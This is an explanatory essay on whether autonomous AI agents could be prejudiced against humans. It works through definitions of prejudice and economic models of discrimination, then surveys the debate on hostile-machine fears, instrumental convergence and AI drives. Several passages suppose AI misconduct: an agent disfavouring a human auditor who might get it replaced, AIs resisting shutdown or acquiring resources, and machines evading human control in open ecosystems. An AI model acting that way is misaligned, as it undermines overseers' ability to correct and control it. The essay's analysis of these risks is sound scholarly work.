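# Would Autonomous AI Systems Be Prejudiced Against Humans?

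## What would it mean for a machine to be prejudiced against humans?

An autonomous AI system chooses its own steps towards a goal, and perhaps the goal itself, with little human direction. Companies use such systems to write software, deal with customers and look for suppliers. As people hand over more of these decisions, it is reasonable to ask whether the systems would treat humans worse than they treat one another, and whether prejudice would be the right word for the cause.

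Social psychologists and philosophers have argued about what prejudice is since the 1950s, and economists have modelled discrimination for about as long. Computer scientists took up the subject later. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) concluded from simulations that prejudice does not depend on sophisticated human cognition and can appear in very simple agents. The paper suggested that this might matter for future autonomous systems. Whether the simulated agents showed prejudice or only something resembling it depends on how prejudice is defined.

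Prejudice differs from discrimination, hostility, indifference and conflict of interest. Prejudice means valuing the members of a category less, or holding worse beliefs about them, in a way that the evidence does not support and that resists correction. Discrimination means treating someone worse because of the category they belong to, whatever the attitude behind it. Hostility means wanting someone to be harmed for its own sake, while indifference means giving their welfare no weight. A conflict of interest exists when one party can reach its goal only by making another worse off. For a machine, "belief" and "value" mean an estimate or a ranking that steers its choices, and the words imply nothing about inner experience.

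### One choice, five explanations

Suppose a company gives an AI purchasing agent a budget and tells it to hire a translator for a technical manual. A human contractor and an AI contractor bid for the job. Both ask $1,000, promise delivery on Friday, and would produce equally good translations. If the agent picks the AI contractor once, that means little, because it had to break the tie somehow. But suppose it picks the AI contractor in ninety of a hundred such pairs.

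| Explanation | Why the AI contractor wins | What would change the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | The agent wants the human to go without the work. | Very little. The agent would even give up something to see the human lose. |
| Prejudice | The agent rates human work lower than the record warrants, or counts a human's gain for less than the same gain to someone relevantly similar. | Good evidence ought to change it, and does not, or does so far too slowly. |
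| Indifference | The AI contractor answers messages in two seconds and the human in two hours. The human's lost income counts for nothing. | A human who answers as fast, or who bids slightly less. |
| Accurate belief | The agent cannot see quality in advance, and AI contractors have made fewer errors in the past. | A verified sample of this human's work. |
| Conflict of interest | The human would also audit the purchasing system and might advise the company to replace the agent. | Dropping the audit from the contract. |

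The human contractor loses the same $1,000 in every row. Someone who saw only the hundred choices could tell that humans fare worse, but not why. The last column shows how an investigator could distinguish the explanations, by changing the situation and checking whether the agent's choice changes too. An agent whose goal leaves humans out may harm them far more than a mildly prejudiced one, and an agent with good grounds for distrusting a particular human may look prejudiced when it isn't.

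### Antipathy, error and resistance to evidence

Textbook accounts usually begin with Gordon Allport, the American social psychologist who published *The Nature of Prejudice* in 1954. He defined prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization" (quoted in Sibley and Barlow, 2016). This definition combines a feeling, an error and a certain rigidity, and Allport used the rigidity to distinguish prejudice from prejudgement. He wrote that prejudgements become prejudices only if they are "not reversible when exposed to new knowledge" (quoted in Vinten, *On Prejudice*, 2025).

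Whether a negative view rests on an error also matters. Allport held that Americans who were hostile to Nazi leaders during the Second World War were not prejudiced, because abundant evidence about the party's policies supported their view. Definitions that leave out evidence can count such views as prejudice. In 1995, the psychologist Rupert Brown defined prejudice as any negative attitude, emotion or behaviour towards people because they belong to a particular group. The philosopher Miranda Fricker objected that, under this definition, anyone who thinks badly of a neo-Nazi for being one would count as prejudiced.

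In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Fricker explains prejudice using a case from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming community and believes that women are not half as competent as men at abstract thinking. He has never met a woman who pursued it, the local library has only men's books on such subjects, and the men around him agree. Fricker regards his belief as an honest mistake, given his evidence. Then Solomon goes to university and studies alongside women who are plainly good at abstract thought. If his belief still doesn't change, Fricker holds, this shows that it is irrational and a prejudice.

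In *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, Begby accepts the story but disputes the verdict. He defines a prejudice as a negative and false stereotype about a social group, however the person came by it. He points out that stereotypes rarely claim that all members of a group are alike. They are more like "ducks lay eggs", which people rightly accept even though male ducks don't. Solomon presumably thinks that women are less able on average, but that they vary widely. He would expect to find the exceptions at a university, which selects for ability, so the women he meets there fit his belief and give him little reason to drop it. Even if he had started with a much lower opinion of women, the new evidence might only require him to believe in a smaller gap, which would leave him less prejudiced but still prejudiced.

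A purchasing agent could end up in Solomon's position. Suppose its records make it 90 per cent confident that human translators are worse on average, and it meets humans only through a marketplace that admits only the very best. A good human translator is then almost as likely to turn up if the claim is true (95 per cent, say) as if it is false (99 per cent). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the ratio of those two likelihoods. After ten good translators in a row, an agent that applies the rule correctly is still about 86 per cent confident. If the ten had been drawn at random from all human translators, with likelihoods of 50 and 90 per cent, the same calculation would have brought its confidence below 3 per cent.

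Begby grants some force to the reply that Solomon ought to look for better evidence, but thinks it proves too much, since nearly everyone fails in the same way. Many people, for example, distrust used-car salesmen because of anecdotes they have never checked. In a short essay, *Prejudiced Belief*, Begby compares prejudices with past scientific theories, most of which turned out to be false even though the scientists who held them may have had good evidence at the time.

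Vinten defends the older view, partly with an argument from the philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano. Some general statements, such as "American barns are red", report how common a trait is. Others attribute the trait to something in the nature of the kind. "Sea turtles are long-lived", for example, is true even though a great many of them die young. Sexist and racist claims are of the second kind, because they attribute a failing to what women or members of a racial group are by nature. Evidence about causes therefore bears on them, as well as evidence about how common the failing is. Solomon will learn that universities long shut women out, and he will meet women whose ability he cannot explain away as exceptional. Napolitano concedes that this does not settle whether a prejudice could ever be rational.

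The philosopher Thomas Kelly raises another objection, to the version of the definition in Begby's 2021 book *Prejudice*, which omits the word "false". Kelly imagines people who disagree about whether men are more violent than women. One believes, on solid evidence, that men are more violent. Another has the same evidence but refuses to believe it because she wants there to be no difference. Under Begby's definition, the person who follows the evidence is prejudiced and the one who ignores it is not.

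The older view suits machines better because it lets us test for prejudice, as distinct from honest error, by giving the system good evidence and seeing whether its judgement changes. Begby's argument shows that this test is harder to run than it looks, since an agent that keeps its low opinion of human translators after meeting a few excellent ones may be reasoning well. The test needs evidence that should change the agent's opinion, such as a fair sample of translators, or a reason to think that whatever went wrong in the old records had nothing to do with the translators being human.

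### Whether prejudice needs a feeling

Allport's "antipathy" is a feeling. If prejudice requires feeling, a machine that feels nothing cannot be prejudiced, however badly it treats people. Psychologists have since loosened this requirement, partly because relations between unequal groups often mix affection and admiration with contempt, and people can be fond of a group they keep in a lower place. Brown's definition allows prejudice to be an attitude, an emotion or a behaviour. Begby's stereotype is a belief and contains no feeling. Fricker stays closer to Allport. On Vinten's reading, her later papers describe prejudice as resistance to evidence that comes from an affective investment, which is roughly an emotional stake in the belief.

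Whitaker and colleagues went furthest in the other direction. Each agent in their simulation has a number, α, between 0 and 1, which they call its prejudice level. When the agent judges an outsider, it multiplies the outsider's reputation by (1 − α). With α at 0.5, an outsider who has earned a reputation of 4 counts as a 2. This captures something real, since being an outsider reduces the credit an agent gets for its conduct. But α doesn't represent why the agent discounts outsiders. Humans often do so because of a feeling, which also explains why argument so seldom helps. A machine's discount might be just as hard to change for different reasons, such as how its developers trained it. It seems best to treat feeling as the usual human cause of prejudice and leave open whether prejudice could have another, though anyone who takes Allport's word literally will disagree.

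### Tastes and beliefs in economics

Economists approached discrimination through choices, so their tools carry over easily to software. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalls that he began in the 1950s by dropping the assumption that employers look only at productivity and customers only at the goods. He assumed that people also care whom they deal with, and he measured the strength of each such preference by a "discrimination coefficient". In the usual notation, a buyer with coefficient d who faces a price p behaves as if the price were p(1 + d). A purchasing agent with a coefficient of 0.2 against humans treats a human's bid of $1,000 as $1,200, so it would hire an equally good AI at $1,150 and waste $150 of the company's money. Becker drew attention to that cost. In a 1993 remark quoted by the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation,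 he used the words "I'm losing" to describe the position of an employer who turns down an equally productive but cheaper black worker.

The harm such a taste does depends on the market. Becker showed that the wage gap between equally productive groups can be much smaller than the prejudice behind it, if enough firms can specialise in employing the people others avoid. He also doubted that competition always eliminates the taste, especially where customers or fellow workers hold it. The harm to human translators would therefore depend largely on what share of the buying the biased agents controlled and whether enough other buyers remained.

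The other main theory needs no dislike. Edmund Phelps, in 1972, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1973, analysed what economists now call statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker who cannot observe quality uses group membership as a clue. In the standard form of Phelps's model the estimate for an individual is

estimate = r × (test score) + (1 − r) × (group average),

where r, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the test. Say both translators score 80 on a sample page and r is 0.5. If AI translators average 80 and humans average 70, the agent estimates the AI at 80 and the human at 75. The two groups need not even differ on average. Let both average 70, and let the agent be better at judging machine-written samples, so that r is 0.9 for the AI and 0.5 for the human: the estimates become 79 and 75, and the human loses again. A human with a score below the average would gain from the same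 mechanism.

Statistical discrimination of this sort can be accurate and still do damage because, as Becker explains, beliefs about a group can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect members of a minority to be unproductive, those people have less reason to invest in education and training, and without the training they become less productive. Similarly, if purchasing agents stop hiring human translators, fewer people will learn the trade, and the agents' records will then support the decision not to hire them.

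The estimate can also be wrong. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, found that fewer than 7 per cent of empirical papers on discrimination in economics considered inaccurate beliefs at all. They showed, in theory and by experiment, that researchers who overlook false beliefs will mistake them for tastes. Their isodiscrimination curves each plot the combinations of preference and belief that produce the same level of discrimination. In the contractor case, suppose the human has to undercut the AI by $100 to get the job. The bids and the agent's choices would look identical whether the agent had a $100 distaste for humans and judged their work correctly, had no distaste but undervalued their work by $100, or had $40 of one and $60 of the other.

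Bohren and colleagues examine three ways of telling the sources apart: varying how much information the evaluators receive, asking them what they believe, and giving them accurate information. If accurate information removes the gap, ignorance was the cause, but if the gap remains, the inaccurate belief may have had a motive. Giving evaluators accurate information resembles Allport's test of whether new knowledge can reverse a judgement, and an experimenter can repeat it many times on a machine.

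### The welfare weight

A taste for avoiding humans is different from caring little what happens to them, and the second needs its own measure. Let an agent rank outcomes by

V = G + w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …,

where G is how well the outcome serves the agent's own goal, each b is the benefit or harm to one other party, and each w is the welfare weight that the agent gives that party. A positive weight is care, zero is indifference and a negative weight is hostility. Suppose the translation contract would bring a benefit of 10 to whoever gets it, and the agent's weights are 0.5 for the AI contractor and 0.2 for the human. The AI's gain adds 5 to the ranking and the human's adds 2. The AI wins any tie, and it would still win if the human's bid served the company slightly better.

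Prejudice of value is a pattern of this kind, in which an agent gives humans a lower w than others who are alike in the relevant respects. Identifying it therefore requires comparing the weights. The agent in the example is prejudiced against humans even though it cares about them to some extent. An agent with w = 0 for everyone may be dangerous for other reasons, but it is not prejudiced against humans. Neither is an agent with w = −1 for everyone, which is equally hostile to all. An agent that gives 0 to humans and 0.5 to comparable machines is both indifferent to humans and prejudiced against them.

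Much depends on what "alike in the relevant respects" means. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons. They compare denying this to racism, arguing that the material a mind runs on matters no more in itself than skin colour. They meant to protect artificial minds from human prejudice, but a machine that gave humans lower moral status for being made of flesh would also violate the principle. The principle doesn't make every AI contractor the moral equal of the human one. If the AI contractor is a program with no experience of any kind, it may have no welfare to weigh, and an agent that favoured it for the program's sake would be mistaken about the facts. The fair comparison might then be between the human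 contractor and the people who own the program.

A gap in weights can come from a penalty on humans or a bonus for the agent's own kind. Whitaker and colleagues distinguish prejudice against outsiders from favouritism towards the in-group, those an agent counts as its own side, and argue that favouritism does not depend on any negative attitude. An agent that gave humans an ordinary weight and its own kind a bonus would still pass over the human translator. With only two classes of contractor, the bonus and the penalty produce the same choices, so a third class helps. The agent's choices look like favouritism if it prefers contractors built on its own model but treats humans no worse than other companies' systems, and like bias against humans if it ranks them below every kind of machine.

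Prejudice of belief is the corresponding fault in G. The agent's weights may be even, but it rates human contractors lower than the evidence supports, and so expects the company to do badly by hiring them.

### Five requirements

Put together, these accounts yield five conditions that a system would have to meet before anyone could properly call it prejudiced against humans.

1. The system represents "human" as a category. Its choices have to depend on whether it takes a contractor to be human, although it need not use the word. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose lending algorithm never sees an applicant's race and yet turns down black applicants whom a human panel considers as well qualified as the white ones. An auditor might discover that the algorithm relies on addresses in poor districts. Reply times or the style of an invoice could serve a purchasing agent in the same way. If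 the agent wants quick replies for their own sake, however, the category is doing no work, and slow machines will lose out along with slow humans.

2. It has a comparison class. There must be others, such as AI contractors, whom it also values or assesses. A system that deals only with humans and treats them all badly may be hostile or badly designed, but nothing in its conduct singles humans out.

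3. It values or judges humans lower than that class. The difference may lie in the welfare weight, in a taste like Becker's, or in an estimate of quality.

4. The low judgement lacks support or resists correction. Clear cases of prejudice have both faults. An unsupported estimate that gives way to the first good evidence is only a prejudgement in Allport's sense, and a well-supported one that nothing could shift would become a prejudice on the day the facts changed. Welfare weights are not true or false, so for them support has to mean a relevant difference between the parties, and correction means showing that no such difference exists.

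5. The judgement changes what the system does. People can hold a prejudice for years and never act on it, and their diaries or their friends may still reveal it. With a machine the evidence has to come from its choices, ratings and answers, or from some internal state that an investigator can show to affect them.

Begby's account of prejudice does not require consciousness, since a stereotype is a kind of belief and a machine's estimate can play the same part. Neither does Becker's, whose coefficient describes choices, or that of Whitaker and colleagues, whose agents are a few lines of code. On Allport's account, the low judgement of humans has to include antipathy, and if antipathy is something felt, only a conscious system could have it. Fricker's later account instead uses feeling to explain why the judgement resists correction. Bostrom and Yudkowsky define sentience as the capacity for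 experience, such as feeling pain, and sapience as the capacities of higher intelligence, such as responding to reasons. It makes sense to ask whether a system's judgement resists correction only if the system could in principle have responded to reasons, so the five conditions presuppose a little sapience. They presuppose sentience only if prejudice is defined to include a feeling.

Vinten's standard account holds that a prejudiced believer is at fault for mishandling the evidence. A reader may doubt that software can be at fault for anything and still accept that it has mishandled the evidence. The mishandling affects the human contractor's prospects whether or not the software is to blame.

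### Thinking for itself, and how a language model comes to act

Autonomy comes in degrees. In the least autonomous case, a program ranks contractors' bids and a human manager signs the contract. A more autonomous agent hires without asking, but the company still sets the task and the criteria. An even more autonomous agent writes its own criteria, keeps notes on past contractors and decides what work to buy. The most autonomous agent could change the goal itself and pursue something other than saving the company money. "Thinking for itself" means moving up this scale, so that more of what decides the outcome comes from the system.

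An agent can discriminate at any level of autonomy, but the level affects whose attitude the discrimination expresses. If a company tells its agent to avoid human contractors, the agent can comply without having a low opinion of anyone. An agent that writes its own criteria has more room for an attitude of its own. Even an agent that revises its aims has to judge the revisions by a standard it acquired from somewhere.

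Most present-day agents are built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that predicts text, so the model's training is the place to look for any prejudice against humans. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers show it a passage from an enormous collection of human writing, have it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjust the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, they have a base model, which can continue almost any text in the same manner, including a recipe or a robot's speech against mankind in a science-fiction novel.

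A second stage turns it into an assistant model. Developers collect examples of good answers and train the network to produce similar ones. They then have it write many answers, score them, and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. This stage also shapes the model's persona, the character that its answers consistently express.

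An assistant becomes an agent when an ordinary program runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, an email account and a way to pay. The model writes the next action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the job is done. The purchasing agent in the contractor case would work this way. A bias against human translators could enter through the original text, the examples, the scoring, the company's instructions or the agent's own notes.

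This design also makes it harder to say whether a system resists correction. In most deployed agents, the adjustable numbers stay fixed while the agent works, and whatever it learns on the job is kept in its input or its notes. Someone could persuade an agent on Monday that its estimate of human translators was too low, and it might hire them fairly for the rest of the day. If its notes were then lost, it would return to the old estimate on Tuesday. The agent would have accepted the correction, but the underlying model would still have the fault. An investigator who applies Allport's test to such a system therefore has to state whether the test is of the agent or the underlying model.

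## Is the fear of hostile machines a projection of human psychology?

People imagined machines that resented humanity long before anyone could build a machine that might. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of a country have destroyed their advanced machines because a scholar persuaded them that machines were evolving and would one day rule over humans. He expected the machines to treat people fairly kindly, since they would need people to look after them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", factory-made workers do resent humans, and they rise up and kill all but one. Helena, the factory director's wife, has persuaded a scientist to make some of the robots more like people, hoping that they would then hate people less, but her husband answers that nobody hates humans as much as humans do.

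Films have made the idea of hostile machines familiar. The computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* turns on its crew to save itself, Skynet in *The Terminator* starts a nuclear war, and Agent Smith in *The Matrix* tells a prisoner how much humans disgust him. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, recalled in The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* that every press article about AI used to carry a picture of the Terminator. Some academics have imagined something similar. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, one contributor suggested that creative machines might imagine freedom and begin to "chafe" at having been made to serve.

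### The argument from evolution

Critics say the fear of hostile machines rests on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human motives or feelings to something without evidence that it has them. They argue that dominance, resentment and suspicion of outsiders evolved in humans because these traits helped our ancestors compete for mates, status and territory. A designed system has no such history, so we have no reason to expect it to share these motives, however intelligent it becomes.

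Such traits could benefit the people who have them. People are less likely to cheat someone who is known to retaliate even when doing so harms him, so resentment can protect the person who feels it. Suspicion of strangers can also help, even when most strangers are harmless. Suppose that one stranger in twenty is a raider, and that trusting a raider loses 100 units of some survival resource while trusting a friendly stranger gains 3. The average result of trusting a stranger is then 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 100, or −2.15. Avoiding all strangers gives a result of 0, which is better even though nineteen in twenty are friendly.

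Pinker (2015), a psychologist, wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that it does not supply the goal itself. He attributed despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in one species of primate. He found it telling that so few people who predict AI catastrophe imagine an AI that develops "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

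LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal to fight but do not make it want to. People tend to assume that intelligence and dominance always go together because intelligence helped our ancestors to gain social dominance. But female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight, because only the strongest mate. This is better evidence than a comparison between species would be, since the two sexes presumably differ little in intelligence and a good deal in what they compete for. It supports the claim that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, but it doesn't show what else might produce one in a machine.

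Others have applied the argument to particular motives. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015), the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel treats self-interest as a property of things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and observes that computers do not mind being switched off. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) points to pandas, which descend from the same predator as other bears but have become vegetarian without becoming less intelligent. It also traces people's ideas about aliens and ghosts to an innate distrust of possibly hostile outsiders.

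Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why people so easily project human psychology onto machines in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). If a complex trait needs ten genes and half the members of a species carry each one, only one individual in 1,024 (a half multiplied by itself ten times) would have the whole set. Natural selection can therefore build complex traits only from genes that nearly everyone already has. This is why humans everywhere share the same basic emotions, and why our ancestors could predict any powerful intelligence they met, which was always another human, by imagining themselves in its place.

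People also project human psychology onto other minds when doing so contradicts their stated beliefs. Yudkowsky reports a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could attend to many events at once. When the subjects retold stories about God, they described him dealing with one event at a time. Another group read the same stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in place of God and made the same mistake, though to a lesser extent.

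A machine that started without resentment would not reason its way to it after noticing that it worked long hours for no pay, unless it already cared about fair treatment. A draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006), addressed a similar argument about old science-fiction magazines, whose illustrators drew giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. An insect that likes shells would have no reason to change its taste after meeting humans, though an illustrator might defend the picture by saying the insect would come to see that soft skin is nicer.

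Yudkowsky nevertheless considered AI dangerous. He pictured human minds as a tiny circle on an enormous map of possible minds, and thought that anyone who builds a powerful mind without knowing where on the map it lies is taking a terrible risk. He and Nate Soares still hold this view. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the claim that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, even though that claim's conclusion resembles their own. They also criticize *The Matrix* for both assuming that machines are cold because they are machines and having them feel disgust at human emotion. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI to be indifferent to humans and to kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

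### What the argument leaves open

The people who make this argument agree about hostility but disagree about whether AI is dangerous. LeCun and Zador infer that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it and that robots will remain under our command. That conclusion does not follow from the lack of a survival instinct, because a machine without one may still have a goal that its makers did not intend. A machine can also act as a human would without sharing the human's motive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched for winning moves without any passion for chess or wish to prove itself. A machine could likewise acquire resources or resist being switched off because doing so served its goal, without any love of power. This possibility is known as instrumental convergence.

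Pinker also expected engineers to build in safeguards, as they do for table saws, and to have plenty of time to do so, because he thought progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". Readers can accept his psychological argument about alpha males and still doubt this part of his case. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, the economist Robin Hanson later described language models as roughly passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

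The premise that machines have no evolutionary history may not stay true either. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, so it can work on software as well as on animals. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls it strange that debates about AI risk pay natural selection so little attention, since it is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Whether AI would evolve in this way depends largely on who controls its reproduction. The article discusses three scientists, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who distinguish breeding, in which humans decide which systems get copied, from an open ecosystem, in which selection arises without human control. Breeders can select for docility, as they did with dogs. In an open ecosystem, the systems that best evade control would leave the most copies. The article argues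 that we are further from that situation than the three scientists suggest.

The stranger calculation above also doesn't depend on biology. If one in twenty contractors were dishonest, and the losses and gains were the same, a purchasing agent would do best to refuse every contractor it did not know. Whether this policy was prejudice would depend on the five requirements set out earlier, especially whether good evidence could change it. But the agent would have come to distrust strangers much as humans do, without any human ancestry. Experimenters have looked for the same effect in simulated evolution.

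The projection argument is weakest for systems trained on human writing. In 2008, Yudkowsky was considering almost the full range of possible minds. A large language model did not evolve to resent anyone, but it learned from the writing of humans, who did, including their insults, war memoirs and robot stories. This does not show that the finished assistant resents anybody, because a system can predict what an angry person would write without sharing that person's motives. But the lack of an evolutionary history is no longer enough to rule out resentment. Yudkowsky and Soares advise looking at how an AI is made and how it behaves, and human text is a large part of how present systems are made. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training can bring out a hostile persona.

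Pinker's original argument and his 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, both predate these systems. The essay's introduction quotes the alpha-male passage again. LeCun has since turned to a different problem. His conversation with Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), focuses on the limits of current mainstream approaches and what further progress would need. If future systems learn mostly from something other than human text, the argument LeCun and Zador made would regain some force.

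### A self and a side

A machine could take sides against humans only if it saw itself as belonging to another side. Many people suppose that self-awareness would make it do so. In *Will Thinking Machines Think About Themselves?* (2015), the psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin consider how machines might come to have a self. They argue that a self is useful to humans because people live in groups. Someone who wants to protect and enhance their self has a motive to become the kind of person others like and respect, which improves their chances of surviving and having children.

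Tracy and Laurin then describe how machines might come under similar pressure. If machines controlled their own electricity and bandwidth, and their survival no longer depended on human decisions, those with a goal of increasing their own efficiency would tend to last. They would compete for limited resources, and the ones that could form alliances would do best, so they might benefit from becoming social beings with selves. Unlike humans, however, machines could read one another's contents directly. Two computers that permanently shared all their information might count as a single machine, so any self that developed would probably be collective. Tracy and Laurin compare this to the social life of ants, whose close kinship makes sacrifice for relatives worthwhile.

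They end with the hope that machines with selves might feel empathy for humans and at least avoid harming them, since having a self is what lets people recognise that others have selves too. They add that we can hardly expect more empathy from very clever machines than we see in many humans.

The ant comparison gives a further reason for doubt, because ants of many species sacrifice themselves for their nestmates but attack ants from other colonies. If machines merged into one collective self, humans would be among the few thinking beings outside it, and the closeness that made machines considerate to one another might not extend to humans. Machines could also form several collectives, divided by which company ran them, for example, and each might then have human partners and machine rivals. The essay gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

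Much of the difficulty comes from using "self" to mean different things. In *The Language of Mind* (2019), the philosopher David Chalmers thinks it natural for a general AI to have a model of itself. A purchasing agent's self-model might include the facts that it is a program with a budget of $50,000 and a poor record with Japanese manuals, and that the company will replace it on Friday. The agent could represent all this without minding being replaced. Tracy and Laurin mean a self that its owner wants to protect and enhance, which adds a motive to the model. To take sides, the agent must also class some others as its own kind and give their welfare more weight than everyone else's.

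In animals, selfhood and a sense of purpose tend to occur together, which may explain why we expect them together in machines. Murray Shanahan, a researcher in AI and robotics, notes that every animal has a sense of purpose and displays a kind of unity or selfhood in pursuing its goals. Another contributor to the Edge collection objects to the idea that a machine that became self-aware would then develop its own agency. People have trained robots to recognise themselves in mirrors, but the contributor sees neither logic nor evidence for the claim that agency would follow.

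### Is it any less anthropomorphic to expect kindness?

Parental love, sympathy and gratitude are also products of evolution. If a machine's lack of an evolutionary history gives us no reason to expect it to hate us, it also gives us no reason to expect it to care about us. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky urges readers not to think up reasons why a powerful AI would be friendly. He recalls that before the 1960s, many biologists expected natural selection to produce pleasant results and found elaborate arguments for why it would. They were disappointed, because natural selection does not select for what people find pleasant.

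Even in a 2016 reply arguing with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan accepts that AIs are not "automatically nice". The suggestion from Pinker that machines would develop along female lines fits less well with Pinker's own argument. It works as a joke mocking male prophets, but taken literally it replaces one human temperament with another, and a machine has no more reason to develop along female lines than male ones.

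Designers could try to make machines kind. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving them an innate "unconditional love for all humans". They would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and would be rewarded when humans were happy. Yudkowsky objected that a system trained this way might learn something its makers did not intend. A network that can tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face, and a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with those pictures instead of making anyone happy. Hibbard replied that the comparison did not hold for machines that learn from reward in general, and in his own later design, people confirmed whether the machine had recognised happiness correctly. Although the two disagreed about whether the method would work, neither supposed that machines would come to love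 humans without being designed to.

The argument from evolution removes the reason to expect a machine to give human welfare a negative weight, as well as the reason to expect a positive one. If we knew nothing else about the machine, it would most plausibly give the welfare of humans, like that of everyone else, a weight near zero.

### The charge that humans are the prejudiced ones

In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson suggests that people readily treat AIs as alien and threatening partly out of prejudice, since some recoil from the very idea of a metal mind. He attributes the rest to fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he argues that early AIs will share many human values and habits of thought because companies will build them to fill jobs designed for humans and to feel comfortable to work with.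 He adds that law and competition do more than mutual fondness to keep the peace among people today, and he expects them to do the same among very intelligent organisations.

On one reading, Hanson is also objecting to the assumption that AIs would act as a single side. Psychologists use the term "out-group homogeneity" for the tendency to see outsiders as all alike. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't see themselves as a group. AIs might be just as divided.

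The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the charge in a series of essays on otherness and control. As he reconstructs it, people who worry about AI fear future machines more than future humans because they expect machines to be more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies that machines would differ from humans in either way, so he attributes the extra fear to partiality for one's own kind.

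Carlsmith first answers that the best-known people who worry about AI do not object to its being made of silicon. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him are generally willing to care about the welfare of an AI that can be happy. Carlsmith also argues that some differences do justify fear. If you dislike murder and your neighbour Bob likes it, you have good reason to keep power away from Bob. Allport similarly accepted that Americans had good reason to oppose the Nazis. Whether the fear of AI is justified then depends on whether future AIs will be dangerous, and Carlsmith finds Hanson's case on this point weak. He argues that an AI could fit smoothly into the economy without having values much like ours, and that laws protecting humans may not hold once AIs have most of the physical power.

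Carlsmith takes another part of Hanson's argument more seriously. Hanson believes that human values have changed greatly over history, mostly for reasons other than careful thought, and will keep changing even without AI. Our distant descendants might therefore hold values as foreign to us as any machine's. Hanson asks why we may control what machines care about if we have no right to control what our descendants care about, and he points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith replies that this proves little, because everyone is glad to have been created with the values they have. He thinks it would be better to ask whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad too. Aristotle defended slavery, but if he could have come to see that he was wrong, he would have had reason to welcome its abolition. Hanson, however, denies that reason drove most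 such changes, and in that case the Greeks might have been horrified by us even after long reflection. Carlsmith concludes that people who care how the future goes have grounds to influence it, but should still feel uneasy about controlling the values of those who come later, including machines.

Pinker's and Hanson's reassurances are hard to reconcile. Pinker thinks machines will not turn on us because they need not resemble us, whereas Hanson expects early machines to resemble us a good deal and finds that comforting. Humans live at peace with most of their neighbours, but they also favour their own group and distrust strangers. A machine that picked up human habits of thought could also pick up that favouritism and distrust.

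## Could a machine harm humans without holding anything against them?

A machine that gave no weight to human welfare would not aim to hurt anyone, but it could still do great harm if it pursued something that people needed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still cause harm. He expected advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

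Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepted the idea behind the word "drive" but disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid getting into trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A machine could likewise acquire resources for practical reasons, without any urge to have them.

### Any goal, similar means

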